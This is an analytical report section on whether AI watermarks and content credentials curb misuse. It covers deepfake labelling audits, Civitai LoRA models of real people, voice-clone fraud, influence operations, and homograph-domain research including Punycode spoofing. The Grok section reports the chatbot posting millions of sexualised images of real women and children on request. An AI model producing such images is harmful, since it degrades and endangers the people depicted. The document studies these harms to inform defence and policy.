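Uploading freshly made files tests platforms under good conditions, because nobody has tried to remove the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues studied other people's posts instead, collecting 10,722 from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. They searched for words linked to public risks, such as "war", "disaster", "police" and "politician", and for words such as "deepfake" and "aigenerated". Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts by eye.

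Among the 400 sampled posts from the risk-related searches, the researchers identified 43 deepfakes, in the broad sense of synthetic scenes that could pass for real. Only 14 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly half. Across the whole sample, deepfakes with a visible view count had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

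The platforms had labelled 61% of the test uploads, almost twice the share for these deepfakes. Attackers who switch generators or remove marks would produce a gap like this, but so would several innocent causes. Somebody may have downloaded a video from a platform that had stripped its metadata, then posted it on another. The creator may have happened to use a small app that never added a mark. It isn't possible to tell from the posts which of these happened.

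Posts tagged with words such as "aigenerated" were more likely to carry a label, probably in part because honest creators also label their own work. On Instagram and TikTok, creators had applied about 40% of the AI labels in the full collection. The share used to be much higher. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the research group AI Forensics found only one label on TikTok that the platform had added itself. Automatic labels have made labelling less dependent on creators' honesty, but whether a post gets labelled still depends on which generator the creator used.

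### Publishers who sign their own material

News organisations use content credentials to identify their own genuine photographs and footage. The BBC was one of the six companies that started work on the format in 2021, and the Associated Press is a member of C2PA. Signing genuine material remains voluntary, because the EU's marking duty covers only AI output.

A social media platform that strips all metadata from uploads will remove the credential from a signed news photograph, just as it would from the Post's Sora clip. The Code encourages platforms to preserve metadata that marks AI content, but it doesn't encourage them to preserve credentials on genuine material. Viewers can't infer anything from a missing credential on a platform that removes them all.

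The credential can survive on the publisher's own website, but a reader who has checked the web address already knows whose site it is. Signing is probably most useful between professionals, for instance when a news agency sends a file directly to a newspaper rather than through a platform.

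## Recorded misuse: the tools and channels attackers chose

Audits show how easily someone can find a generator that adds no mark, but not whether attackers look for one. The direct evidence comes from records such as police cases, child protection hotline files, counts of models on download sites, and the reports AI companies publish when they ban abusive customers. Some attackers avoided any tool that could identify them, while others openly used a well-known company's chatbot. In several successful deceptions, the choice of generator hardly mattered.

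### Downloadable models of real people

An open-weight image model can't draw most private individuals, because its training data contains few or no pictures of them. Users get around this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on file on photographs of one person and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted these add-ons on Civitai, a site where people share image models. By December 2024 the site hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Nearly all were meant for lifelike pictures of an identifiable person. Some of these people were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of 2,083 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

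These figures count models, and one download can lead to thousands of images or none, not necessarily sexual ones. About 15% of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people on the site itself, so uploaders had reason to be discreet. The study also covered only sites that distribute open-weight models, so it could not have found hosted generators such as Midjourney. It shows that open-weight tools for this kind of abuse are plentiful and popular, but not that most abusers use them.

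Stability AI's releases provide better evidence on whether these users switch when a tool stops serving them. In November 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on pictures filtered to remove adult content. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among models tagged as sexual on Civitai, 37,075 were built on the first generation of Stable Diffusion, 186 on the second, and 19,015 on SDXL, a later version that the company appears to have trained on adult pictures again. People who wanted sexual images evidently stayed with the old model, which nobody could withdraw, until a more useful one arrived. The versions also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

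These users abandoned Stable Diffusion 2.0 because it couldn't make the images they wanted. A watermark would have given them much less reason to leave, since it doesn't change what a picture shows.

Attackers also moved to another distributor when one banned their models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned models of real people. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, which left some of them up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles still reduce harm, even when determined people can get around them. Their argument has some support, because 5,000 is only about a seventh of the number of celebrity models Civitai had hosted half a year earlier, although at least one other site also archives Civitai's models.

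### Grok on X

In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues also searched Reddit for mentions of the video tool in Grok, xAI's chatbot. They found it less disproportionately linked to sexual content than the leading open-weight models, but that finding was out of date within weeks.

Grok has its own account on the social network X, where anyone could reply to a photograph and ask it for an altered version. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41%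 of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a total of about three million sexualised images, partly because it also counted images of men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and extrapolated from that share. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could add further error.

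The account that posted these AI images was called Grok, so every viewer knew which generator had made them without a watermark or a checking tool, but knowing this protected nobody. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a sexualised picture of herself, even though viewers already knew it was fake.

Restricting the generator did reduce the number of images. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and output fell significantly. The following week it barred requests to Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither step covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that AI-generated sexual images on the platform extend well beyond those made with Grok.

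X could see which account had requested each picture from Grok, but the people who used it seem not to have cared. Grok required no installation and posted its output where the victim and her followers would see it. Few users are likely to have expected any consequences, so they had little reason to switch to an open-weight model.

### Child abuse material

People who make child sexual abuse material with AI face prison, and many choose their tools with that risk in mind. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to get such material removed, follows their discussions on the dark web. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), open-source models remain these offenders' "tool of choice" because they run on the offender's own computer, with no moderation. Members of some forums warn each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, saying they worry that the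 company keeps records that could identify them. A few forums ban anyone who tries to use these services.

This is the clearest evidence of switching in these records. It fits the simple model of switching costs, but the forum users were worried about account records and surveillance, not watermarks. A hosted service that kept logs would deter them just as much without watermarking its output.

The forums may be unrepresentative, because their members are probably more careful than most offenders. The 101 images in the Grok sample, by contrast, came from people who made their requests in public.

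In 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. They identified 3,443 videos, compared with 13 in 2024. According to the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, such totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and open-source video models became far more widely available that year. The number of such videos therefore almost certainly rose steeply, but not necessarily 260-fold.

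The count also depends on provenance information, because analysts record an item as AI-made only if its source or metadata indicates this. Some files list the models and add-ons that produced them, which may help an investigator, but offenders can often remove this information. The most realistic and most carefully cleaned files therefore tend to be counted as photographs.

### What a mark can do for the person depicted

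The Internet Watch Foundation says the effect on survivors is deeply traumatic whether an image came from a camera or from software. Some offenders train models on photographs of real abuse, so a woman now in her twenties finds new images of herself as a child being shared.

Deception can add to the harm. One survivor, whom The Guardian called Megan, feared that altered images would make it look as though the abuse hadn't hurt her. A label could correct that impression for viewers who read it, but it would not take the images out of circulation.

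A mark is more useful to investigators. If a watermark identifies a hosted generator, police can ask the company which account made the picture. A watermark trained into an open-weight model identifies only the model, which thousands of people may have downloaded. Such a watermark could still help link pictures to each other, and it might partly survive the small amount of training in a LoRA, as Rebuffi and colleagues' image watermarks survived gentle fine-tuning.

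Police also have to work out quickly whether a picture shows a child who is in danger now. A reliable mark could help them sort synthetic images from photographs faster. Investigators can safely use a mark as a lead, but not as a reason to stop looking for a child. An AI watermark doesn't rule out a real victim, because the software may have altered a photograph of actual abuse. An offender could also add a forged watermark to a genuine photograph so that investigators put it aside. The charity already warns of defendants who claim that real evidence is AI-made, and a forged watermark would give such a claim some technical support.

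### Cloned voices and faked video calls

In voice or video fraud, the public rarely learns which generator the attacker used. In January 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video meeting in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all fake. The worker made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had worked from publicly available footage but did not publicly name the software.

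In July 2024 a Ferrari manager received WhatsApp messages and then a phone call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The manager asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A year later, somebody imitated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in text and voice messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The sender used Signal, with a display name that looked like a State Department email address. Public accounts of these two cases don't identify which generator was used.

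An ordinary phone call could not have carried a content credential, because credentials are attached to files and the phone network delivers compressed sound in real time, with nowhere to put a manifest. Video meetings have much the same problem. The fraudster's software can present itself to the meeting program as a webcam, and the program then compresses whatever picture it receives. A meeting service could sign each participant's stream, but the signature would identify the account rather than the face on screen.

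The fake Rubio voice messages were files, so they could have carried provenance credentials. But almost no genuine voice messages do, so the foreign ministers could not have inferred anything from a missing credential.

A watermark hidden in the audio might survive a call, but it would help only if the fraudster had chosen a voice service that adds one and the victim's phone or meeting software could detect it. Someone trying to steal $25 million has every reason to avoid such a service. The Ferrari manager's question worked regardless of which generator the caller used, as would calling the real executive back on a known number.

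Some AI-assisted fraud uses only text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia using both ChatGPT and an automated chatbot. OpenAI could identify the generator because the fraudsters had accounts with the company. A text watermark would probably not have helped the young men much, since chat messages are usually far too short to carry a detectable one.

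### The New Hampshire robocall

Outsiders identified the tool used in the best-known political case of voice cloning. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in an imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them to save their votes for November. Within days, the voice security company Pindrop concluded that the recording had probably come from ElevenLabs, a hosted voice-cloning service, and ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account responsible.

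In February 2024 a New Orleans magician told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs to make the robocall recording that imitated Joe Biden's voice. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him $150 for it. Kramer admitted his part, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, fined him $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

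The hosted tool left a trail in this case. Pindrop recognised the generator from characteristics of the sound, ElevenLabs could find the account, and the man who had used it could be asked what he did. But investigators had a second trail unrelated to AI, because phone companies could trace the calls to the firm that had placed them. This makes the case weaker evidence for marking than it first appears.

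The tracing also came too late for the voters, who heard a familiar voice and had no way to check it. The calls displayed the phone number of a former head of the state's Democratic Party. The case is now almost three years old, and anyone planning a similar call today could use one of many open-weight voice models. Investigators would still have the phone records, but there would be no account to suspend.

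### Doppelganger and its copies of news sites

Attackers can also deceive people by imitating a publisher, and then they may not need a generator. The Doppelganger campaign had copied at least 17 news outlets, including Bild and The Guardian, when EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed it in September 2022. Two years later the US Justice Department attributed the campaign to Russian companies directed by the Kremlin and seized 32 of its web domains.

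The operators first registered a look-alike domain. For The Washington Post, they changed the ending of the address from .com to .pm. They then copied the site's logo and layout, published a false article on the copy, and spread links to it through advertisements and fake accounts on social media. They did not need to break into the newspaper's real website.

If the Post had signed every photograph and article on its own site, someone who followed a link to the copy would still have found an unsigned page, like almost every other page on the web. They would have noticed something wrong only if they knew that the Post signs its work and checked for a signature, and a reader that careful could have checked the web address instead.

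Software could check for signatures more consistently than people. A social media platform that knew the Post signed everything could warn users whenever an unsigned page used the Post's name and logo. But the platform would first have to recognise that the page was posing as the Post, and then the wrong web address would be enough to show that it was fake.

A signature could even have helped the operators, because a content credential on a photograph covers only the photograph, not the page around it. If they had copied a signed picture from the Post and placed it beside an invented story, a checking tool would have correctly reported that the picture came from the Post.

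The credential on a genuine article helps when someone circulates an altered version, because a fact-checker with both versions could show which one the newspaper had signed. Doppelganger's articles were new, so the Post had no original to compare them with. It could only deny having published them, and the lack of a signature would support that denial only if the paper had publicly committed to signing everything it published.

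A convincing copy of a site may still attract few readers. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* lists Doppelganger among operations whose names reflect their spammy character, and finds that some campaigns of this kind get minimal engagement with the material they mass-produce. The number of copied sites is therefore evidence that imitation is easy, but it doesn't measure how many people believed the copies.

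### A front research centre and seven invented journalists

In October 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts behind two campaigns that created their own sources instead of copying existing ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was original research by these employees. A content credential on it would have correctly named a real author and shown that AI had not written it, but the centre was deceiving readers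 about who was paying for the work.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to unnamed superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it for some fake leaked documents and for scripts of audio recordings. Marking would have had little effect on the internal reports, which the public was never meant to see.

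Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes how the operation reached real newspapers. By their own account, the operators used a fake email address in May 2026 to pose as the education authority in Lima, Peru. They told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. If the newspapers had signed those stories, their signatures would have been valid. The deception relied on the email, which the schools needed a way to check.

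The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names about the US-Iran conflict to small and medium-sized publications. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches to editors. They also used it to generate batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

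The articles and comments can be usefully compared because the same people used the same generator for both. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. The articles benefited from the outlets' existing audiences and reputations, including one outlet's almost two million Facebook followers, while the comments had no existing audience. OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. It rated the Russian campaign 5, higher than any it had disrupted before, though it warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

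A credential on the published articles would have identified the outlet that ran them, which would have made the invented journalists look more reliable. Checks before publication would have been more useful. An editor who required a verified identity, which C2PA's format can optionally carry, would have exposed an invented journalist. A video call or a request for references might have done so too. The operators could have responded by recruiting real writers, as the Russian centre did. A text watermark would have shown the editor only that an AI model had helped with the wording, which is also true of many honest submissions.

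Another Russian front used the names of real experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) reported that the company had banned accounts used to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute's website listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Much of the academic work on the site appeared to be copied from other authors. Even if the original papers had been signed, anyone could have pasted their text into a new page without the credential. An author who found the copy could have used the signed original to help prove authorship, but a visitor to the institute's site would have seen nothing unusual.

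### Why the cases can't be added up

Counting these incidents by generator can't show which kind of tool attackers prefer, because each source covers only some tools. OpenAI's reports will always feature OpenAI's models, and a survey of Civitai will always find open-weight models.

A company that hosts a model sees only part of what its abusers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other companies' generators. OpenAI could read the prompts but could not see which generator had made the videos or whether it marked its output. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) added that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The same operation can therefore involve both participating and non-participating generators.

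In cases that begin with a victim, the generator is often unknown, and investigators are more likely to identify a hosted one. Suppose that in 1,000 hypothetical incidents, attackers used hosted generators in 300 and open-weight models in 700. If investigators identified the tool in 40% of the hosted cases and 5% of the open-weight cases, they would have 120 hosted cases and 35 open-weight ones. Hosted generators would then make up 77% of the cases with an identified tool but only 30% of all cases. The New Hampshire robocall became a standard example partly because investigators could identify the tool used.

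Databases that collect incidents from news reports can introduce further errors. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) says that Grok produced around three million "non-consensual sexualized images". The figure is evidently an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which classified images by pose, clothing and similar features, not by consent. Many of the images were surely made without consent, but nobody had counted how many. The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated.

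## Measurements of look-alike domains and homograph attacks

Look-alike domains are easier to count than cases of misuse. The company that runs an address ending such as .com keeps a list of the names under it, called a zone file. Researchers can download many of these files and search them for names that resemble famous ones. Such counts go back about twenty years. In the attacks they cover, the real owner keeps full control of its name.

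### How a homograph works

Domain names originally contained only Latin letters, digits and hyphens. In 2000 Verisign, the company that runs .com, began testing internationalised domain names, which can also contain characters from Chinese, Arabic, Cyrillic and many other scripts. The computers that look up addresses still use only the original characters, so software uses a method called Punycode to convert each internationalised name into those characters.

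Zheng (2017), in *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, gives the example of "аpple.com", whose first letter is the Cyrillic а. Its Punycode form is xn--pple-43d.com. The prefix "xn--" marks a converted name, "pple" contains the ASCII letters, and "43d" encodes the Cyrillic а and its position.

In Punycode, "43d" stands for 4,720, a number that encodes both the letter missing from "pple" and its position. The letter can go in any of five positions, and 4,720 divided by 5 is 944 with a remainder of 0. The remainder is the position, counting from zero, so the missing letter comes first. The quotient identifies the character. Punycode starts counting at 128, just after the ASCII characters, and 944 + 128 is 1,072, the number Unicode assigns to the Cyrillic а. The Latin a is number 97. Computers treat the two letters as different characters, but they look the same in most fonts.

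*ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019) traces the homograph attack to 2002, when Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher registered an imitation of microsoft.com that contained the Russian letters с and о. According to a comment in Mozilla's public bug tracker, somebody registered domains in January 2005 that imitated the names of Amazon, Microsoft and PayPal, each with one foreign letter.

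Browser makers came to rely on showing a name's Punycode if it mixed alphabets that don't normally go together, so a visitor to the false "аpple.com" would see xn--pple-43d.com in the address bar. In 2017 Zheng got round this defence by registering a name in which every letter was Cyrillic.

| Position | Letter in apple.com | Letter in Zheng's name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latin a (U+0061) | Cyrillic а (U+0430) |
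| 2 and 3 | Latin p (U+0070) | Cyrillic р (U+0440) |
| 4 | Latin l (U+006C) | Cyrillic ӏ (U+04CF) |
| 5 | Latin e (U+0065) | Cyrillic е (U+0435) |

Chrome, Firefox and Opera all displayed the look-alike domain as apple.com. Apple's real address still worked, and Apple could do nothing on its own site to warn anyone.

### Homographs that people registered

In the first substantial measurement, *Cutting through the Confusion* (2006), Holgers, Watson and Gribble looked for victims of look-alike domains as well as the domains themselves. They recorded nine days of web traffic from the computer science department at the University of Washington, where 828 computers visited 3,425 sites. For each site, they generated look-alike names by replacing up to three characters, including plain substitutions such as the digit 1 for the letter l, and checked which names existed.

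They found 399 registered look-alikes, which imitated 298 of the sites (9%). Only 12% used international characters. Most displayed adverts, and the few that copied the real site were parodies or warnings about homographs. None of the 828 computers visited any of them.

This result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence. Even if the department had been typical of web users, zero visits would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one user in 280 over nine days, or about 180,000 people in a country with 50 million users. Computer scientists are also presumably harder to fool than most users.

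Later studies searched whole zone files. In *A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names*, Liu, Lu and colleagues searched 56 zone files from autumn 2017, which contained 154 million names, including 1.4 million internationalised ones. Their software rendered each internationalised name as an image and compared it with images of the 1,000 most visited sites' names. It found 1,516 close matches, 91 of which looked identical to the original.

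Only 100 of the 1,516 homograph domains were on any of three blacklists of malicious addresses. Liu and colleagues also opened 100 of the 1,516 sites by hand and identified only one clear attack, an imitation of the Chinese payment service Alipay. Most of the sites they opened didn't load, were for sale, or carried only adverts or test pages. The blacklists contained 6,241 internationalised names in all, so homographs were a small part of the abuse of such names. Many of the others advertised illegal gambling in Chinese without imitating anyone.

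Liu and colleagues swapped one letter at a time in the 1,000 famous domain names and got 42,671 convincing look-alikes, of which only 237 were registered. They tried to buy ten of the unregistered ones, and the seller approved every order.

Blacklists probably miss many malicious names, though. In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Quinkert, Lauinger and colleagues detected almost 3,000 homographs of technology companies and financial institutions over eight months, then checked the sites' activity daily for more than five months. They found several phishing and scam campaigns, some lasting months, and a widespread scam that promised free shoes. In many cases, the usual blacklists had not listed the site or listed it days or weeks after the researchers found it. The 2017 data therefore probably contained more than 100 malicious names, though nothing suggests that most of the 1,516 were malicious.

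A May 2019 study by Suzuki and colleagues shows how much these counts depend on the method. They compared 141 million .com names with the 10,000 most popular .com sites. Using Unicode's standard list of confusable characters, they found 436 homographs. When they added their own list, made by automatically comparing the shapes of characters, they found 3,280 in the same data.

Some of the 3,280 homographs were not imitations. For example, perú.com and expansión.com are correctly spelled Spanish words that happen to resemble sites without the accent. About half of the names (1,647) had a working web server, and 693 of these sites were for sale or earned money from adverts. Another 178 belonged to the imitated company and forwarded visitors to its real site. The longest of three blacklists contained 242 of the homographs, and the other two contained 13 and 8.

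MyEtherWallet, a cryptocurrency wallet, had the most homographs of any site, with 170. Google was second with 114. MyEtherWallet was only about the 7,400th most popular .com site, but its lead makes sense if people registered these names for theft, because stolen cryptocurrency is very hard to get back.

### Typing errors, added words and plain letters

Attackers can make look-alike names without using a foreign alphabet. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a likely typing error, such as youtubee.com, to catch people who mistype the address. In combosquatting, the attacker registers the brand name with other words added, such as youtube-login.com. Nobody types those extra words by accident, so the attacker has to send people to the site with a link in an email, advert or social media post. Homographs also need a link, since people rarely hit a Cyrillic key by mistake. Liu and colleagues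 found very few lookups of unregistered homographs.

Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, measured combosquatting using 468 billion records of domain lookups from 2011 to 2016. The older records came from the largest internet provider in the United States. The researchers chose 268 well-known American trademarks, leaving out names such as Apple and Citi because they also appear in ordinary words like "applejuice" and "cities". They found 2.7 million combosquatting names, which outnumbered typosquatting names by almost 100 to one on a typical day.

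Half of the combosquatting domains added at most eight characters to the trademark, and the extra words usually suited the business, such as "vote" for politics or "cheap" for online shops. A company can work through the finite list of possible typing errors in its trademark, but it can't list every combosquatting domain because an attacker can add almost any word.

Kintis and colleagues checked the 2.7 million names against public blacklists, spam traps, malware records and reports on state-backed hackers, and identified 21,173 as abusive, or less than 1%. Almost 60% of these stayed in the data for more than 1,000 days, measured from the first day a name appeared in the lookup records to the last. This shows that nobody had permanently removed these names, but not how long they were used for abuse. A name that served a phishing page for one week and then sat idle for three years would be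 included in the 60%.

Little of the abuse was phishing. Kintis and colleagues also visited about 1.1 million of the names and found 174 live phishing sites, most of which imitated Facebook or iCloud. They then classified a sample of the other sites by hand. Of the abusive pages, about 70% just exploited the brand's reputation, often to sell something, 16% collected sales commissions they hadn't earned, 14% were surveys, fake technical support and similar tricks, and about 1% were phishing. The mix was much worse for PayPal, where 55% of abusive names led to such surveys and tricks and 6% to phishing.

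A fourth method swaps look-alike characters within the plain alphabet, such as "rn" for "m", so browsers never convert the name to Punycode. Simpson, Moore and Clayton studied it in *Ten years of attacks on companies using visual impersonation of domain names* because criminals use such names to pose as a supplier by email and ask for payment into a new bank account. They checked about 270,000 .com names belonging to medium and large companies and found that people had registered 21,031 of these look-alikes between 2009 and 2019, affecting about 7% of the companies. They could not tell how many of the look-alikes were malicious or whether any attack had succeeded.

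The table separates the names people registered from those with evidence of abuse and from signs that anyone visited.

| Study | Look-alike names registered | Names with evidence of abuse | Signs of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holgers and colleagues | 399, mostly in plain letters | A few copied sites, none of which asked for sensitive information | None from 828 computers in nine days |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,516 homographs | 100 on blacklists | 80% had more than 100 recorded lookups |
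| Suzuki and colleagues | 3,280 homographs | 242 on the longest blacklist | 615,447 lookups of one Gmail imitation |
| Kintis and colleagues | 2.7 million combosquatting names | 21,173 | Lookups rose each year for all names, but stayed flat for the abusive ones |

Not every lookup represents a victim, because security companies' scanners also look up suspicious names, and a person who opens a false site may close it at once. However, the recorded lookups come from only a sample of the internet's servers, so the true totals are higher. The Gmail imitation, an active phishing site, had nearly five times as many lookups as any other active homograph in the study. Most of the others in the top ten carried only adverts. The harm from homographs may therefore have come from a handful of names, which can't be identified from a count of registrations.

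### Did attackers move from one form to another?

Homographs, typing errors and added words all lead to the same kind of false site, so an attacker who loses one method can try another. Combosquatting names already vastly outnumbered typosquatting names in records that ended in 2016, the year before Zheng's demonstration and the browser changes that followed it. The data therefore don't show that attackers began with homographs and turned to combosquatting because of browsers' defences.

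People don't seem to have abandoned homographs afterwards either. Liu and colleagues found 274 homographs of Google, Facebook and Amazon in autumn 2017, and Suzuki and colleagues found 261 in May 2019. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different software and the earlier search covered more address endings.

Homographs also seem to be less popular than typing errors in more recent data. Adjibi, Avgeditis and colleagues (2025), in *The Guardians of Name Street*, generated look-alikes for the 500 largest American companies and checked them against zone files from October 2020 to December 2023. People had registered 367,375 of the 126 million possible typing errors (0.29%), but only 1,601 of the 20 million possible homographs (0.008%). Some of the typing errors must be coincidences, since about a fifth of the companies have names of four letters or fewer, and a small change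 to a short name often gives somebody else's real name. But coincidences are unlikely to explain why people registered more than 200 times as many typing errors as homographs.

Simpson and colleagues found that attackers switched between suppliers rather than between forms of look-alike. Registrations of the plain-letter look-alikes they studied rose sharply from 2013 and peaked in 2015 and 2016. Much of the growth came through Vistaprint, a printing company that offered a free one-month trial of its website builder with a free domain name. Vistaprint took a credit card number at the start of the trial but didn't find out whether the card was stolen until the month was over. When Vistaprint became less useful to criminals in 2016, they replaced it with Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and the hosting company 1&1, and moved again when some of those became harder to abuse.

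By 2019 new registrations had fallen to roughly 1,000 a year. The suppliers' countermeasures may have discouraged some criminals altogether, or the criminals may have switched to other kinds of names, such as combosquatting domains, which this study didn't count. None of these studies followed the same registrants before and after a change such as the browsers' 2017 fixes, which would be a proper test.

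Costs suggest that attackers could easily switch from homographs to combosquatting names, which cost about as much and require no knowledge of Unicode. In the simple model of switching costs, blocking homographs completely would add almost nothing to the expenses of an attacker willing to use a name with "-login" added. The same problem would affect a content credential that displays a verified publisher's name. If the fraudster who imitates the Northfield Courier sets up a company called Northfield Courier News, a checking tool could correctly display that name as verified.

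### How browsers respond

Zheng reported his false apple.com to Google and Mozilla in January 2017, and Google had a fix for Chrome about two months later. Mozilla decided not to change Firefox. Its developers argued that software can't reliably detect a name written entirely in one foreign alphabet, and that registries should refuse such names. If a registry accepted them, as .com's did, they thought the owner of the real name would have to find and register the look-alikes.

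Later that year Liu and colleagues tested ten popular browsers on computers, iPhones and Android phones. All but one version blocked some homographs, though five desktop browsers and one Android browser were still vulnerable to others. Worse, eight of the mobile versions showed the page's title in the address bar instead of the address when they opened an internationalised name. The attacker writes the title, so he could make the bar read "apple.com" whatever the site's real name was.

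Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, the documentation for the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the browser's present rules. Chrome examines each part of an address separately and shows Punycode if the part fails any of about a dozen checks. These are the most important ones:

- Latin, Greek and Cyrillic letters may not appear together, although plain Latin letters may appear with Chinese, Japanese or Korean ones.
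- A name made up entirely of Cyrillic letters that look Latin appears as Punycode under .com, but not under endings such as .ru, where Cyrillic names are common.
- Chrome removes accents and replaces each character with a standard look-alike, which gives a "skeleton" of the name. If the skeleton matches that of a popular site, Chrome shows Punycode.

Chrome also blocks the page with a full-screen warning if the skeleton matches one of the 500 most popular sites or a site the user has recently spent time on. A regular reader of the Northfield Courier's website would therefore get a warning about a homograph of its name, but a newcomer probably wouldn't. The Courier wouldn't have to sign anything for this to work. But none of the checks in the document would catch the Courier's name with "-news" added, because that gives a different skeleton.

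*Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, by Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021), is the most thorough test of browsers' rules against homographs. They ran more than 9,000 test cases on five desktop browsers and two mobile ones, in versions from January 2015 to April 2020. Every browser had weaknesses that would let an attacker display a convincing homograph, and Chrome had reversed some of its rules, allowing certain homographs again. A 2020 bug report to Mozilla by wanggang1107, *IDN homograph spoofing by mixing latin with accented latin extended glyphs*, gave examples on behalf of researchers at the University of Illinois, including names with unusual accented Latin letters and imitations of .gov and .mil addresses.

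These gaps are partly deliberate. If browsers always showed Punycode, homographs would no longer deceive anyone who read the address, but genuine Chinese and Arabic addresses would be unreadable. Chrome's developers say they try to prevent confusion without making the web worse for people who don't use the Latin alphabet. An automatic password manager compares the characters themselves, so it won't fill in an Apple password on a look-alike site whose address uses Cyrillic letters, but it doesn't protect someone who only reads a false news story.

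### Defensive registration, disputes and takedown

A company can buy look-alikes of its own name before anyone else does, a practice called defensive registration. Liu and colleagues found ownership records for 1,111 of their homographs, and only 73 of those belonged to the imitated company. Facebook and Apple seemed to own none of the homographs of their names. The richest companies may now own a larger share of their look-alikes. Barnett (2023), who writes about brand protection, counted 388 homographs of the ten most valuable global brands, and the brands appeared to own 121 of them (31%).

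Among the 500 largest American companies, Adjibi and colleagues found 19,523 defensive registrations, but almost 200 companies had fewer than ten. The companies concentrated on the simplest imitations. They owned 38% of the registered names that differed only in the ending, such as .net for .com, but 14% of the registered homographs and only about 2% of the registered typing errors. Doppelganger's copy of The Washington Post differed only in the ending. These shares are probably too low, because the researchers counted a name only if public records tied it to the company. For example, they left out wal-mart.com, which Walmart almost certainly owns.

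Companies cannot realistically buy every look-alike domain. At $15 each, the 146 million names that Adjibi and colleagues generated would cost the 500 companies about $2.2 billion for one year, excluding combosquatting, which the researchers left out because the possibilities are endless. Buying the names that people actually look up is more sensible. The specialist firms that many of these companies hire seem to do this fairly well, since the names they registered received most of the potential traffic. However, the researchers found many heavily used look-alikes that anyone could still have bought for $15.

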